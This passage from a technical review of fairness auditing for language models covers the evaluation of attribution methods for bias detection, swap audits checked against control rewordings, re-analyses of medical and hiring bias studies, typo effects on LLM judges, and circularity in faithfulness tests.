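| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
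| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |
| Input × gradient, length | 0.49 | 4.89 | 0.32 | 12.35 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.17 | 9.99 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the length-based methods are effective at identifying biased predictions. This is reasonable for BERT, where a correlation of 0.62 means that reliance accounts for about 38% of the variation in unfairness. The best correlation on Qwen3-4B is 0.32, or about 10% of the variation, which is too little to judge whether the prediction for a single comment is biased.

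Gradient length may still be enough to decide which comments to check first. When Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by the length of the gradient, unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points in the higher-scoring half and 0.09 in the other. Asking a model to judge the same predictions worked less well. Qwen3-4B called only 86 of them biased, and these had a lower average unfairness than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B called 399 biased, and these averaged 4.42 points, against 2.35 for the rest.

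The model's confidence could produce much of the contrast between 5.02 and 0.09, which would weaken the evidence that the gradient on the identity term reveals bias. A swap that raises the logit by 0.2 raises a probability of 0.50 by 5.0 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.2. The gradient of a probability shrinks in the same way, because it contains the factor p(1 − p). Uncertain predictions would therefore tend to have both large gradients and high unfairness, even if the model depended on the identity term equally in every comment.

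Wang and colleagues also tried normalising the scores, but report that the raw scores worked best. This fits the confidence explanation, because normalising within a comment removes any factor that all its tokens share. One could test this explanation by correlating unfairness with the gradient on a randomly chosen ordinary word. If that correlation were nearly as high as the one for identity terms, the method would mainly be finding predictions that any edit could change.

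Individual unfairness compares the model's output for a real comment with its output for an edited one, much as occlusion does, so occlusion has a built-in advantage on this test. That advantage can't fully explain the correlations, since the plain gradient alters no text and still reaches 0.50 on BERT. But a high correlation shows only that a method agrees with swapping, and the edited comments can themselves be flawed. Replacing "black" with "white" in "Black Lives Matter", for example, produces a slogan with a different political meaning, and a good classifier might respond to that.

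The unfairness measure also misses bias that affects mentions of all groups equally. If a classifier gave 0.60 to every comment naming a religion and 0.30 to the same comments with the religion removed, its unfairness would be zero. Occlusion would correctly give the religious terms high scores, but under Wang and colleagues' test those scores would not count as evidence of bias.

### The untested choice of baseline

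Wang and colleagues computed occlusion, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients with Captum but do not say which baselines they used. They report only one version of each method, apart from differences in how they combined the scores or handled their signs, so they did not test whether another baseline would change their verdicts on these methods.

The paper specifies replacements for two other calculations. Its faithfulness measure uses the mask token for BERT and the padding token for Qwen3-4B. Its occlusion-based training penalty masks all the identity tokens at once. Neither choice shows which replacement was used to compute the scores in the table.

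If they kept Captum's defaults, the baseline was probably zero. According to Captum's *KernelShap* documentation, the program uses zero when the user supplies no baseline, and Captum's *Algorithms Comparison Matrix* describes zeros as the usual replacement in methods that remove features.

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on the program's input. Zero is the zero vector if the input is embeddings, but if the input is token IDs, it is the first token in the vocabulary, which is the padding token in BERT, the start-of-text token in RoBERTa and an exclamation mark in Qwen3. A study that uses the same setting for every model could therefore compare BERT's response to padding with Qwen3's response to an exclamation mark, which is not a neutral baseline in a test for abusive comments.

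*Captum: A Unified and Generic Model Interpretability Library for PyTorch* warns that the quality of all three methods depends on a baseline that users must choose carefully. Haug, Kasneci and colleagues (2021) found that baselines can significantly alter how well attribution scores discriminate, and that simple ones such as the zero vector are common.

The baseline could have little effect on Wang and colleagues' correlations. If it shifted every occlusion score by the same amount, the scores' correlation with unfairness would not change. Such a shift could still change verdicts based on a threshold, and a shift that varied from comment to comment would change the correlation too.

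KernelSHAP's results were probably poor for a different reason, which is that it ran the model too few times to determine a separate score for every token. On BERT it took 0.138 seconds per comment, while occlusion took 0.330. Occlusion runs the model about once per token, so if each run took equally long, KernelSHAP used fewer than half as many runs as there were tokens. The default in Captum's function signature is 25 runs. At that number, each run would have taken 5.5 milliseconds and occlusion would have made about 60 runs, a plausible number of tokens for a comment. As with LIME in the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, more samples might have improved the results considerably.

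### Faithful explanations and bias detection

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful an explanation method is and how well it finds bias. On BERT, DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness but a middling correlation with unfairness, while the absolute value of occlusion had almost the lowest comprehensiveness and the highest correlation.

The sign of the scores explains that last result. If an auditor ranks tokens by absolute value, the top tokens include evidence both for and against the prediction. Masking them all at once has opposite effects that partly cancel, so comprehensiveness is low. Individual unfairness has no sign, so an auditor measuring it can ignore the sign of the identity term's score without losing information.

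Wang and colleagues give two further reasons. The first is that their test of bias detection uses only the scores of identity tokens, whereas faithfulness measures depend on the scores of all tokens. The second is that faithfulness measures remove words, whereas measures of unfairness compare one group with another. The difference between 0.30 and 0.02 in the opening example illustrates the second reason. A method can perfectly measure the effect of removing an identity term and still poorly predict the effect of replacing it with a term for another group.

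Their conclusion is too general. They tested 15 of the 16 variants on each model. The rank correlation between a variant's comprehensiveness and its correlation with unfairness is −0.04 on BERT but 0.56 on Qwen3-4B. With sufficiency instead of comprehensiveness, it is 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. Faithfulness therefore doesn't help in choosing a method for BERT. It may help somewhat for Qwen3-4B, though integrated gradients with the mean has the third-highest comprehensiveness on that model and almost no correlation with unfairness.

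Wang and colleagues also tested whether people could find bias by looking at the scores, in a small study with six annotators and 48 comments. The annotators' bias ratings correlated with unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores and at 0.34 when they saw signed ones. The correlation was 0.12 for input × gradient with the length, which had done well in the automatic test. With so few comments, only the larger differences deserve much weight, but a good correlation in the automatic test doesn't guarantee that an auditor will reach the right verdict.

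### Choosing the fairest of several models

A developer may want to use the scores to choose between models. Wang and colleagues trained seven versions of each encoder, one in the ordinary way and six with methods meant to reduce bias. For each decoder, they compared four prompts. They ranked the versions and prompts by average absolute reliance score on one set of comments, and checked the ranking against average unfairness on another set.

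No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on the first set of comments. For the decoders, the direct measurement put the four prompts in the correct order. It also often takes less compute, because it needs only one extra run of the model for each alternative group. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against using attribution scores to select models.

They suggest that methods for reducing bias change a model's attribution scores as well as its behaviour, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. Removal artefacts could add to this difficulty. Suppose that masking an identity term lowers one model's output by 0.05 because of the lost word and by 0.20 because of the mask token, while for a second model the figures are 0.15 and 0.02. The reliance scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the first model appears to depend more on the identity term when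 it actually depends less. In this example, the artefact is the same for every comment within a model, so it doesn't affect the correlation within that model. Removal artefacts can't explain why methods without a baseline fail, but the typical size of a gradient can also differ between models for reasons unrelated to bias.

Even a correct ranking by unfairness would not settle which model is fairest, because unfairness here is measured by swapping the groups in comments. The BERT version with the lowest average unfairness for race, 0.50 percentage points against 3.17 for ordinary training, had learned to do well on this test by training on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped. But the share of toxic comments it missed differed between the two racial groups by 18.45 points, compared with 10.04 for the ordinary version.

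### Training a model to lower its scores

Some developers use the scores as a target in training. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) penalised a toxicity classifier whenever integrated gradients gave high scores to identity words. The classifier did not get worse at its original task, and it did better on fairness measures computed from template sentences.

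Wang and colleagues tried a similar penalty for race on BERT, choosing its strength separately for each fairness measure. With the version based on the mean, the gap in missed toxic comments fell from 8.85 to 2.14 points, but average unfairness fell only from 3.64 to 2.98. The gap in the share of harmless comments wrongly called toxic rose from about 1 point to more than 3. Evidently, a model can still treat the groups differently after the score of an identity term is lowered relative to a baseline.

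A penalty of this kind could also make bias harder to detect with the method used to measure it. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test on models trained with such penalties, occlusion and most of the length-based methods still detected unfair predictions. Attention scores became much less useful, especially when the penalty targeted attention. Integrated gradients also detected less after training with gradient-based penalties. More generally, a developer can make a biased model look unbiased on perturbed inputs.

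## Verdicts about bias from swapping identities, compared with ordinary rewording

Wang and colleagues judged attribution scores by how well they agreed with swaps, but the effect of a swap must itself be compared with the effect of ordinary rewording. Suppose an auditor changes "man" to "woman" in 1,000 messages and 150 of the model's answers change. That looks like bias, unless an edit unrelated to gender would also have changed about 150 answers.

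A swap audit measures the effect of an edit directly. It doesn't divide the output among the words, so it needs no rule for removing a word. But the auditor credits the whole change in output to the identity group, even though part of it may be the model's reaction to the edit itself, similar to the artefacts caused by removing a word.

Researchers also use "baseline" to mean the amount of change that any edit would cause, rather than a reference input. They measure it with control rewordings, which keep the meaning of the text and alter about as many tokens as the identity swap does. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of edit on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. It uses two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained to imitate it.

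| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by control rewording | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The p-value is the probability of an excess at least this large if the swap had no more effect than the rewording. An auditor who ran only the swap on the smaller model would find about 137 changed diagnoses and might report gender bias, although rewording one sentence changed about 130. The paper's abstract gives only the smaller model's result. On the larger model, the swap changed about 13 more answers than the rewording did, which is modest evidence of an effect specific to gender.

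### Why a swap changes more than the group

Yang and colleagues explain the problem using treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption in causal inference that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. Under this assumption, for example, a drug works equally well as a tablet or a syrup. A patient's gender also has many versions in a text. The auditor can change "male" to "female", "he" to "she", or one first name to another, and each edit also changes how common the words are and which other words they usually accompany. Every swap is therefore a compound treatment that combines the group with the words that express it, so "the effect of gender on the output" has no single value until the auditor specifies which words to change.

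*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (January 2026) found that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. Names are especially hard to interpret. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), a name carries information about cultural background and perceived social status, and names also differ in how often they appear in the training data.

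Causal inference offers several ways to deal with this. The auditor can define the edit so narrowly that only one version is left, vary the wording and check that the effect stays the same, or estimate an average effect over the versions. Yang and colleagues take the last approach, asking whether the swap changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size. This shows whether the swap as a whole has an unusual effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the words. Varying the wording comes closer to doing that. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews (2026) used two names for each group in one set of cases and ten in another, so that the quirks of a single name would not be mistaken for a group effect.

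Some auditors don't need to know which signal in a name causes the effect. If a model gives worse advice to people called Lakisha, those people are worse off whichever signal is responsible. These auditors still need a control, because the model's advice might change as much with any change of name.

### Matching the control to the swap

To make a control rewording, Yang and colleagues calculate the share of tokens that the identity swap changes and have GPT-5.2 reword the text so that the same share changes, to within half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts meets this target, they use the closest one that doesn't exceed it. In one message about arm pain, the gender swap changes one token out of 58, and the control changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

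The control rewording has to change as much of the text as the identity swap does, because larger rewordings change more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word identity swap with a control that rewrote half the text would therefore make the swap look harmless.

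Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that leave the answer the same. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the model's probabilities before the edit (P) and after it (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Sridhar and colleagues used to measure missingness bias. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of 0.021.

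For each text i, they then calculate

Δ_i = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, reworded)

and test whether the average of Δ_i is above zero. Comparing both edits of the same text is more precise than comparing two separate sets of texts, because a borderline case tends to react strongly to any edit.

### The MedPerturb claim

The main re-analysis concerns MedPerturb, a dataset of edited patient descriptions. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that gender and style edits influence language models more than they influence human experts. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound unsure, or added colourful language such as "wow". Four models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as a lab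 test.

Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability as the mutual information between the answers before and after an edit, which is high when the first answer predicts the second. The mutual information was higher for the students in nearly all comparisons.

Mutual information can't support the conclusion, because it is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same. A model that says "yes" to 99 patients out of 100 and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.056 (using natural logarithms), whereas a clinician who says "yes" to half the patients and changes one answer in ten has 0.37. The models in the study almost always recommended resources and hardly ever recommended managing at home. Gourabathina and colleagues gave this imbalance as their reason for using mutual information.

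The study had no control rewordings, so even a better measure could not have shown whether the models reacted to gender specifically or to any edit. Yang and colleagues added these controls, using 100 of the patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colourful language on the 8B model. Colourful language changed that model's answers about managing at home more often than rewording did, by 17 percentage points. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect on either model. The effects of the gender edits also did not exceed that of an even simpler control, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the text.

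The controls for the gender edits were good, with 196 of 200 coming within half a percentage point of their target. Style edits often rewrote more than half of the text, and most of their controls changed fewer tokens than the edits did. That makes the five significant results slightly less convincing, although half of the controls for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target.

A weaker test leaves the prompt unchanged and uses sampling noise as the control. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect several responses to the original prompt and several to the edited one. They then reshuffle the responses between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

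Yang and colleagues ran a test of this type on the 24 combinations of edit, question and model in their MedPerturb analysis. Fourteen exceeded sampling noise, including the gender swap on the 70B model for two of the three questions. Twelve of these 14 were not significant against the control rewordings. An auditor who checked only for sampling noise would have reported all 14 as effects of gender or style. The stricter control may not be the only reason 12 were no longer significant, because the two tests also use different statistics, and Yang and colleagues don't try to separate the causes.

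Sampling noise also differs between decisions. *Instability Floors* (2026), cited by Young and Matthews, measured a clinical agent that changed its decision in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. An identity swap that changed 10% of decisions would therefore exceed the overall rate but fall well below the rate for controlled substances. The paper advises against relying on one pooled figure for this reason.

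### The size of a change and its direction

The JSD and the share of changed answers measure how much an output changes but not in which direction. Bias normally has a direction, so a test that ignores direction can miss it.

Suppose that rewording a text shifts the log-odds of "yes" by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Swapping the identity adds the same random variation but also lowers the log-odds by 0.5 every time. With 100 texts, the average shift after the swap would typically be about 3.5 standard errors below the average after rewording, which is strong evidence of bias. The average squared shift, which is roughly what the JSD measures for small shifts, would be only about 1.1 standard errors higher. An auditor who tested only the size of the shifts, and not their direction, would probably miss the bias.

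Yang and colleagues took 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a benchmark of high-stakes decisions about people, and compared a white man aged 60 with 14 profiles that each differed from him in gender, race or age. Changing his race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 on the 70B model, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. Yet on both models, none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of the control rewordings. They conclude that the demographic effect is "statistically indistinguishable" from the effect of a paraphrase of the same size.

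Yang and colleagues ran only tests that ignore direction, so their conclusion is too strong. If the rewordings caused no average shift of their own, a shift of 1.00 over 70 scenarios would pass even the corrected threshold as long as the differences between swap and rewording had a standard deviation below about 2.8. They don't report that standard deviation. As they point out, the result doesn't overturn the original DiscrimEval study, because that study tested Claude 2.0.

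**A test of direction.** Yang and colleagues did test direction on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The regression was

y_swapped − y_control = β·d + ε

where y is the log-odds of "professor", d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is the remaining variation. On both models β was about −0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. Making the person female therefore lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit, which would take a probability of 50% to 38%. Most biographies were so far from the boundary that this made little practical difference. The swap changed less than one percentage point more of the answers than the rewording did.

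This is the paper's most convincing design. The biographies contain equal numbers of women and men, so half the swaps go in each direction, and any shift that an edit causes regardless of gender cancels out. The choice of control therefore hardly matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the rewording with a fixed, irrelevant sentence, β stayed between −0.49 and −0.57.

The choice of control mattered much more on Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, where the swaps went in one direction only. On GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, changing the patient from White to Asian lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 relative to the fixed-sentence control and by 0.004 relative to the rewording. Only the first difference is significant. Both comparisons use the same swapped texts, so the two controls must differ by about 0.08, and at least one of them isn't neutral.

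Yang and colleagues also repeated the original Q-Pain comparison of 28 pairs of groups and found five significant differences. For four of these, rewording the text also had a significant effect, which they take as a reason to doubt that race was the cause. That inference is weak because a model can react to both race and rewording. Only a direct test of the difference between the two effects would show whether race has an effect beyond that of rewording.

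### What a null result can rule out

Yang and colleagues checked that their method can detect a real effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the answers on the 8B model and 96% on the 70B model, far more than rewording did. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the 8B model, only one of the five measures was significant, with a p-value of 0.046.

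These checks show that the method works in extreme cases, but not that it would find a bias affecting 3% of patients. The MedPerturb analysis had only 100 cases, and Yang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to limit false alarms. With 12 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.004. If rewording changes 10% of the answers and swapping identities acts independently of it, the swap would have to change nearly 30% for a comparison of the two percentages to detect the difference four times out of five.

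In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the JSD was far more sensitive to small effects than the share of changed answers was. But the simulated swap added random variation in both directions, so the simulations don't show how well the JSD detects a consistent shift against one group.

The rewordings can also hide a bias. In a medical text, changing a word can alter the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, so some of the change in the model's output after a "harmless" rewording may be a reasonable response to a new meaning. The identity swap must then have a larger effect to stand out from the rewordings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result means only that the swap is indistinguishable from the control.

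Two audits from autumn 2026 also estimated how large a bias they could have missed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction. They then planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller one included zero. This is a more informative positive control than asking whether the patient is male, because it shows the size at which detection starts to fail.

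Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests, which test whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. For hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places, which is below their margin of 0.067. For lending and triage, the audit was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the margin.

Young and Matthews compared patients of four races and two sexes across 24 configurations of 17 models. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. A smaller study in the same paper detected no difference for opioids, but it could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews used no control rewordings, but these would have added little, because they test whether ordinary rewording could explain a detected difference, and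 there was none to explain.

### Neutral words as controls

A paraphrase can change a different part of the text than an identity swap does, so an auditor can get a closer match by putting a neutral word exactly where the identity term would go. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a multiple-choice task in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*. They added "White", "Black" or "standing" to the description of a person and measured the change in F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

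| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Average | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

Adding "standing" moved the first three models' accuracy slightly in the opposite direction from adding "Black", so the effect of adding any word can't explain the shifts for "Black". This result is clearer than most of the paraphrase results, partly because the comparison keeps the direction of the change. The words had barely any effect on the two Qwen models, so the average across the five models describes none of them well.

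A higher F1 means more correct answers, so the table shows that three models are sensitive to the word "Black", not that they treat Black people worse. The control is also a single word, "standing", which may be an odd description in some of the texts. Zhang and colleagues call this control limited.

For names, the closest control is another name from the same group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" to measure how much changing the name matters when gender and race stay the same.

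Varying neutral details can also prevent a misreading of a null result. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties across names are not evidence that the models recognised a test for racial bias and hid a preference. The ties are not evidence of fairness either, because the instructions allowed ties and the applications were identical.

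When the applications differed in quality, being listed first measurably helped candidates, raising them by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049 standard deviations, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. An auditor who always listed the same group first could still mistake an effect of order for bias.

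Rewording controls need the same care as identity swaps. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to change the rating difference between Black and white applicants by 0.32 points. However, the names were paired with different applications in the two groups, and when they compared the same applications, the change shrank to 0.01.

### Typing errors and model judges

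Some edits that preserve meaning push the measured bias in a consistent direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied language models as judges of bias. The judge reads a response to a loaded question about two people, such as "Who lacked the stamina?", and decides whether the response points to one of them or to neither. Ryu and colleagues added typing errors to about 30% of the words in 3,822 responses and compared each judge's decisions on the clean and altered versions.

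| Judge | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The Llama judge labelled about 1,710 of the clean responses as pointing to one person, and about 1,950 when the responses contained typing errors. The measured bias therefore rose by 14%, although the responses made the same claims. For GPT-5.4, the increase was only six responses. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge can pick a person from a fragment that is still readable, but has to understand the whole response to conclude that it favours neither.

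The counts don't show that the judges adopted stereotypes, because Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether the judges picked the person a stereotype would suggest, or whether their decisions on the clean texts were right. A judge may also have matched a misspelt name to the more similar of the two options. Under any of these explanations, the Llama judge would still be unsuitable for comparing two groups of writers if one group makes more typing errors, because that group would appear more biased.

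The wording of the prompt can similarly affect comparisons between models. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that the ranking of models by social bias fluctuated when they changed the instructions or examples. Before making any comparisons, an auditor can test for both problems by adding typing errors to a sample of the texts, rewording the judge's instructions, and checking whether the measured bias changes.

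## Verdicts about which explanations are faithful and whether they agree

An auditor with two explanations of the same output has to decide which one to believe, if either. A common approach is to look for consistency, but the word covers three separate findings:

- **Agreement between methods:** different methods give the highest scores to the same words, for the same model, input and baseline.
- **Stability across baselines:** one method gives the highest scores to the same words when the auditor changes the baseline.
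- **A stable ranking of methods:** a faithfulness test puts the methods in the same order whichever removal operator it uses.

Agreement between methods, stability across baselines, a stable ranking of methods and faithfulness don't guarantee one another. In the linear program that ranks complaints, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree exactly, yet changing the baseline moves the highest score from "refund" to the exclamation marks. So agreement between methods doesn't show that the choice of baseline is harmless. The plain gradient is stable across baselines because it doesn't use one, but in Bastings and colleagues' experiments it identified either nearly all of the planted tokens or fewer than half, depending on how they combined the slopes. A ranking of methods can also be stable while putting the same poor method first every time.

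### Grading an explanation with its own removal operator

A faithfulness test is circular if it removes words in the same way as the method it grades. In the invented example of "Spielberg's new film is long", occlusion with a mask token gave "Spielberg's" a score of 0.25, and occlusion with deletion gave it 0.04. Suppose the scores for "long" are 0.10 and 0.12. The mask version then ranks "Spielberg's" first and the deletion version ranks "long" first. The auditor grades each version by removing its top word and measuring how far the output falls:

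| Operator used in the test | Drop for "Spielberg's" (mask version's choice) | Drop for "long" (deletion version's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Deletion | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Each version of occlusion scores best on the test that uses its own operator. This is inevitable when the test removes one word, because occlusion picks the word whose removal causes the largest drop, and the test measures that drop.

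A circular test can still expose estimation errors, such as LIME scores based on too few samples, but it can't expose effects caused by the removal method itself. If masking "the" lowers the output by 0.15 purely because of the mask, a test that uses the same mask will measure the same 0.15 drop and seem to confirm that the word matters.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares attribution methods including Value Zeroing, which scores a token by setting its representation inside the model to zero. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in tests that remove or restore tokens and measure the change in probability. That claim is too strong for tests that remove many tokens at once, since two redundant words can each score near zero and still matter together. In their own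 test, which counted changed answers instead, Value Zeroing had the best average for removal on a Llama model, but raw attention weights beat it on a Mistral model.

Completeness is a poor test for a similar reason. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method designed to make its scores add up to f(x) − f(b) passes trivially. Nguyen cites a proof that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features.

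Hase and colleagues tried optimizing sufficiency directly with a random search that draws many sets of tokens, computes the sufficiency of each and keeps the best. With the same amount of computation, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Whether the search produces better explanations depends on whether sufficiency is what the auditor wants. They discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model counts the 8s and 1s in a sequence to decide whether there are more 8s. Keeping a single 8 preserves the answer, so a search can return that one digit even though the model counted them all. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault then lies in the objective, not the search. They are right, but this also means that an explanation with excellent sufficiency can leave out most of what the model used.

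Madsen and colleagues define an attribution as faithful only relative to a family of interventions, such as masking, and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. This definition allows explanations that predict the effects of masking by construction. But an ordinary decoder wasn't trained on masked inputs, so an audit of one doesn't meet the training requirement, even if it grades the explanation with the same mask.

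### A test that rewrites the important words

Grading with a different operator avoids the circularity, but most operators also produce strange inputs. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tried to solve this for decoders by using a second language model, the editor, to write natural replacements for the words marked as important.

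They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small decoder: one they fine-tuned for each classification task, and an instruction-following one they used without further training. The tasks were SST-2, IMDB and AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics. For each text, an attribution method scored how much each token favoured the model's answer over its second choice. The researchers masked the top 10% of tokens and had the editor fill the gaps so that the text would fit the second choice. If the model's answer didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. They considered a method more faithful if the answer changed after less masking.

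The editors were three decoders, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B, trained to reconstruct a text from its unmasked tokens and its label. Each training example consisted of a text with between 5% and 50% of its tokens masked at random, followed by the true label, a special marker and the original text. In the test, the editor received the model's second-choice label instead of the true one, so it would tend to fill a gap in a positive review with a negative word.

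The researchers compared the editors with three simpler ways of altering the same tokens: deleting them, replacing them with a mask or unknown-word token, and blocking attention to them.

To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used the classifier's negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. They computed it for 200 original texts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so about 1% of unaltered texts exceed it. The table gives the percentage of altered SST-2 texts above the threshold, averaged over five levels of replacement. The column headings give the version of Gemma and the method used to select tokens for replacement. Occlusion here means setting a token to zero.

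| How the tokens were altered | Fine-tuned, gradient length | Off-the-shelf, gradient length | Off-the-shelf, occlusion | Off-the-shelf, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Editor, GPT-J 6B | 0.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 |
| Deletion | 0.5 | 21.9 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| Attention masking | 0.1 | 80.8 | 62.6 | 70.6 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 99.5 |
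| Unknown-word token | 0.6 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

For the off-the-shelf model, most of the editors' texts were about as probable as ordinary ones, while almost every text with mask or unknown-word tokens exceeded the threshold. The deletion row also shows that the same operator can affect attribution methods differently. Deleting the tokens chosen by gradient length produced a strange text about a fifth of the time, compared with more than four fifths for those chosen by input × gradient. A ranking based on deletion would therefore compare the two methods on inputs of very different quality.

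Some of the detector's 80.8% may reflect lost information. Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged but hides some of the context, which makes the remaining words harder to predict even for a model used to gaps. The low rates for the fine-tuned model are also ambiguous. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute them to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to changes unrelated to its task, but they say it also erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect such changes. The detector is designed to flag 1% of intact texts, so when it flags none of the masked ones, it has probably stopped working.

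For each text, the researchers ranked the attribution methods by how much masking was needed to change the answer, then correlated the rankings from different operators. On the fine-tuned model, the correlations were high for all the operators. This is better evidence than the detector's rates that the choice of operator matters less for that model. On the off-the-shelf model, only the three editors agreed well with one another, and the correlations for the other operators were low.

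Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think out-of-distribution inputs probably caused the inconsistency. However, the editors also differ from the other operators in what they test. Deleting "superb" from a review removes a reason for the positive answer, whereas replacing it with "dreadful" adds a reason for the negative one. The three editors' results may agree partly because they all measure how easily new words can reverse the answer.

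The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked, averaged over the three editors. Lower is better, and a text whose answer never changed counts as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Off-the-shelf, SST-2 | Off-the-shelf, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 33.9 | 31.3 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Input × gradient | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
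| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
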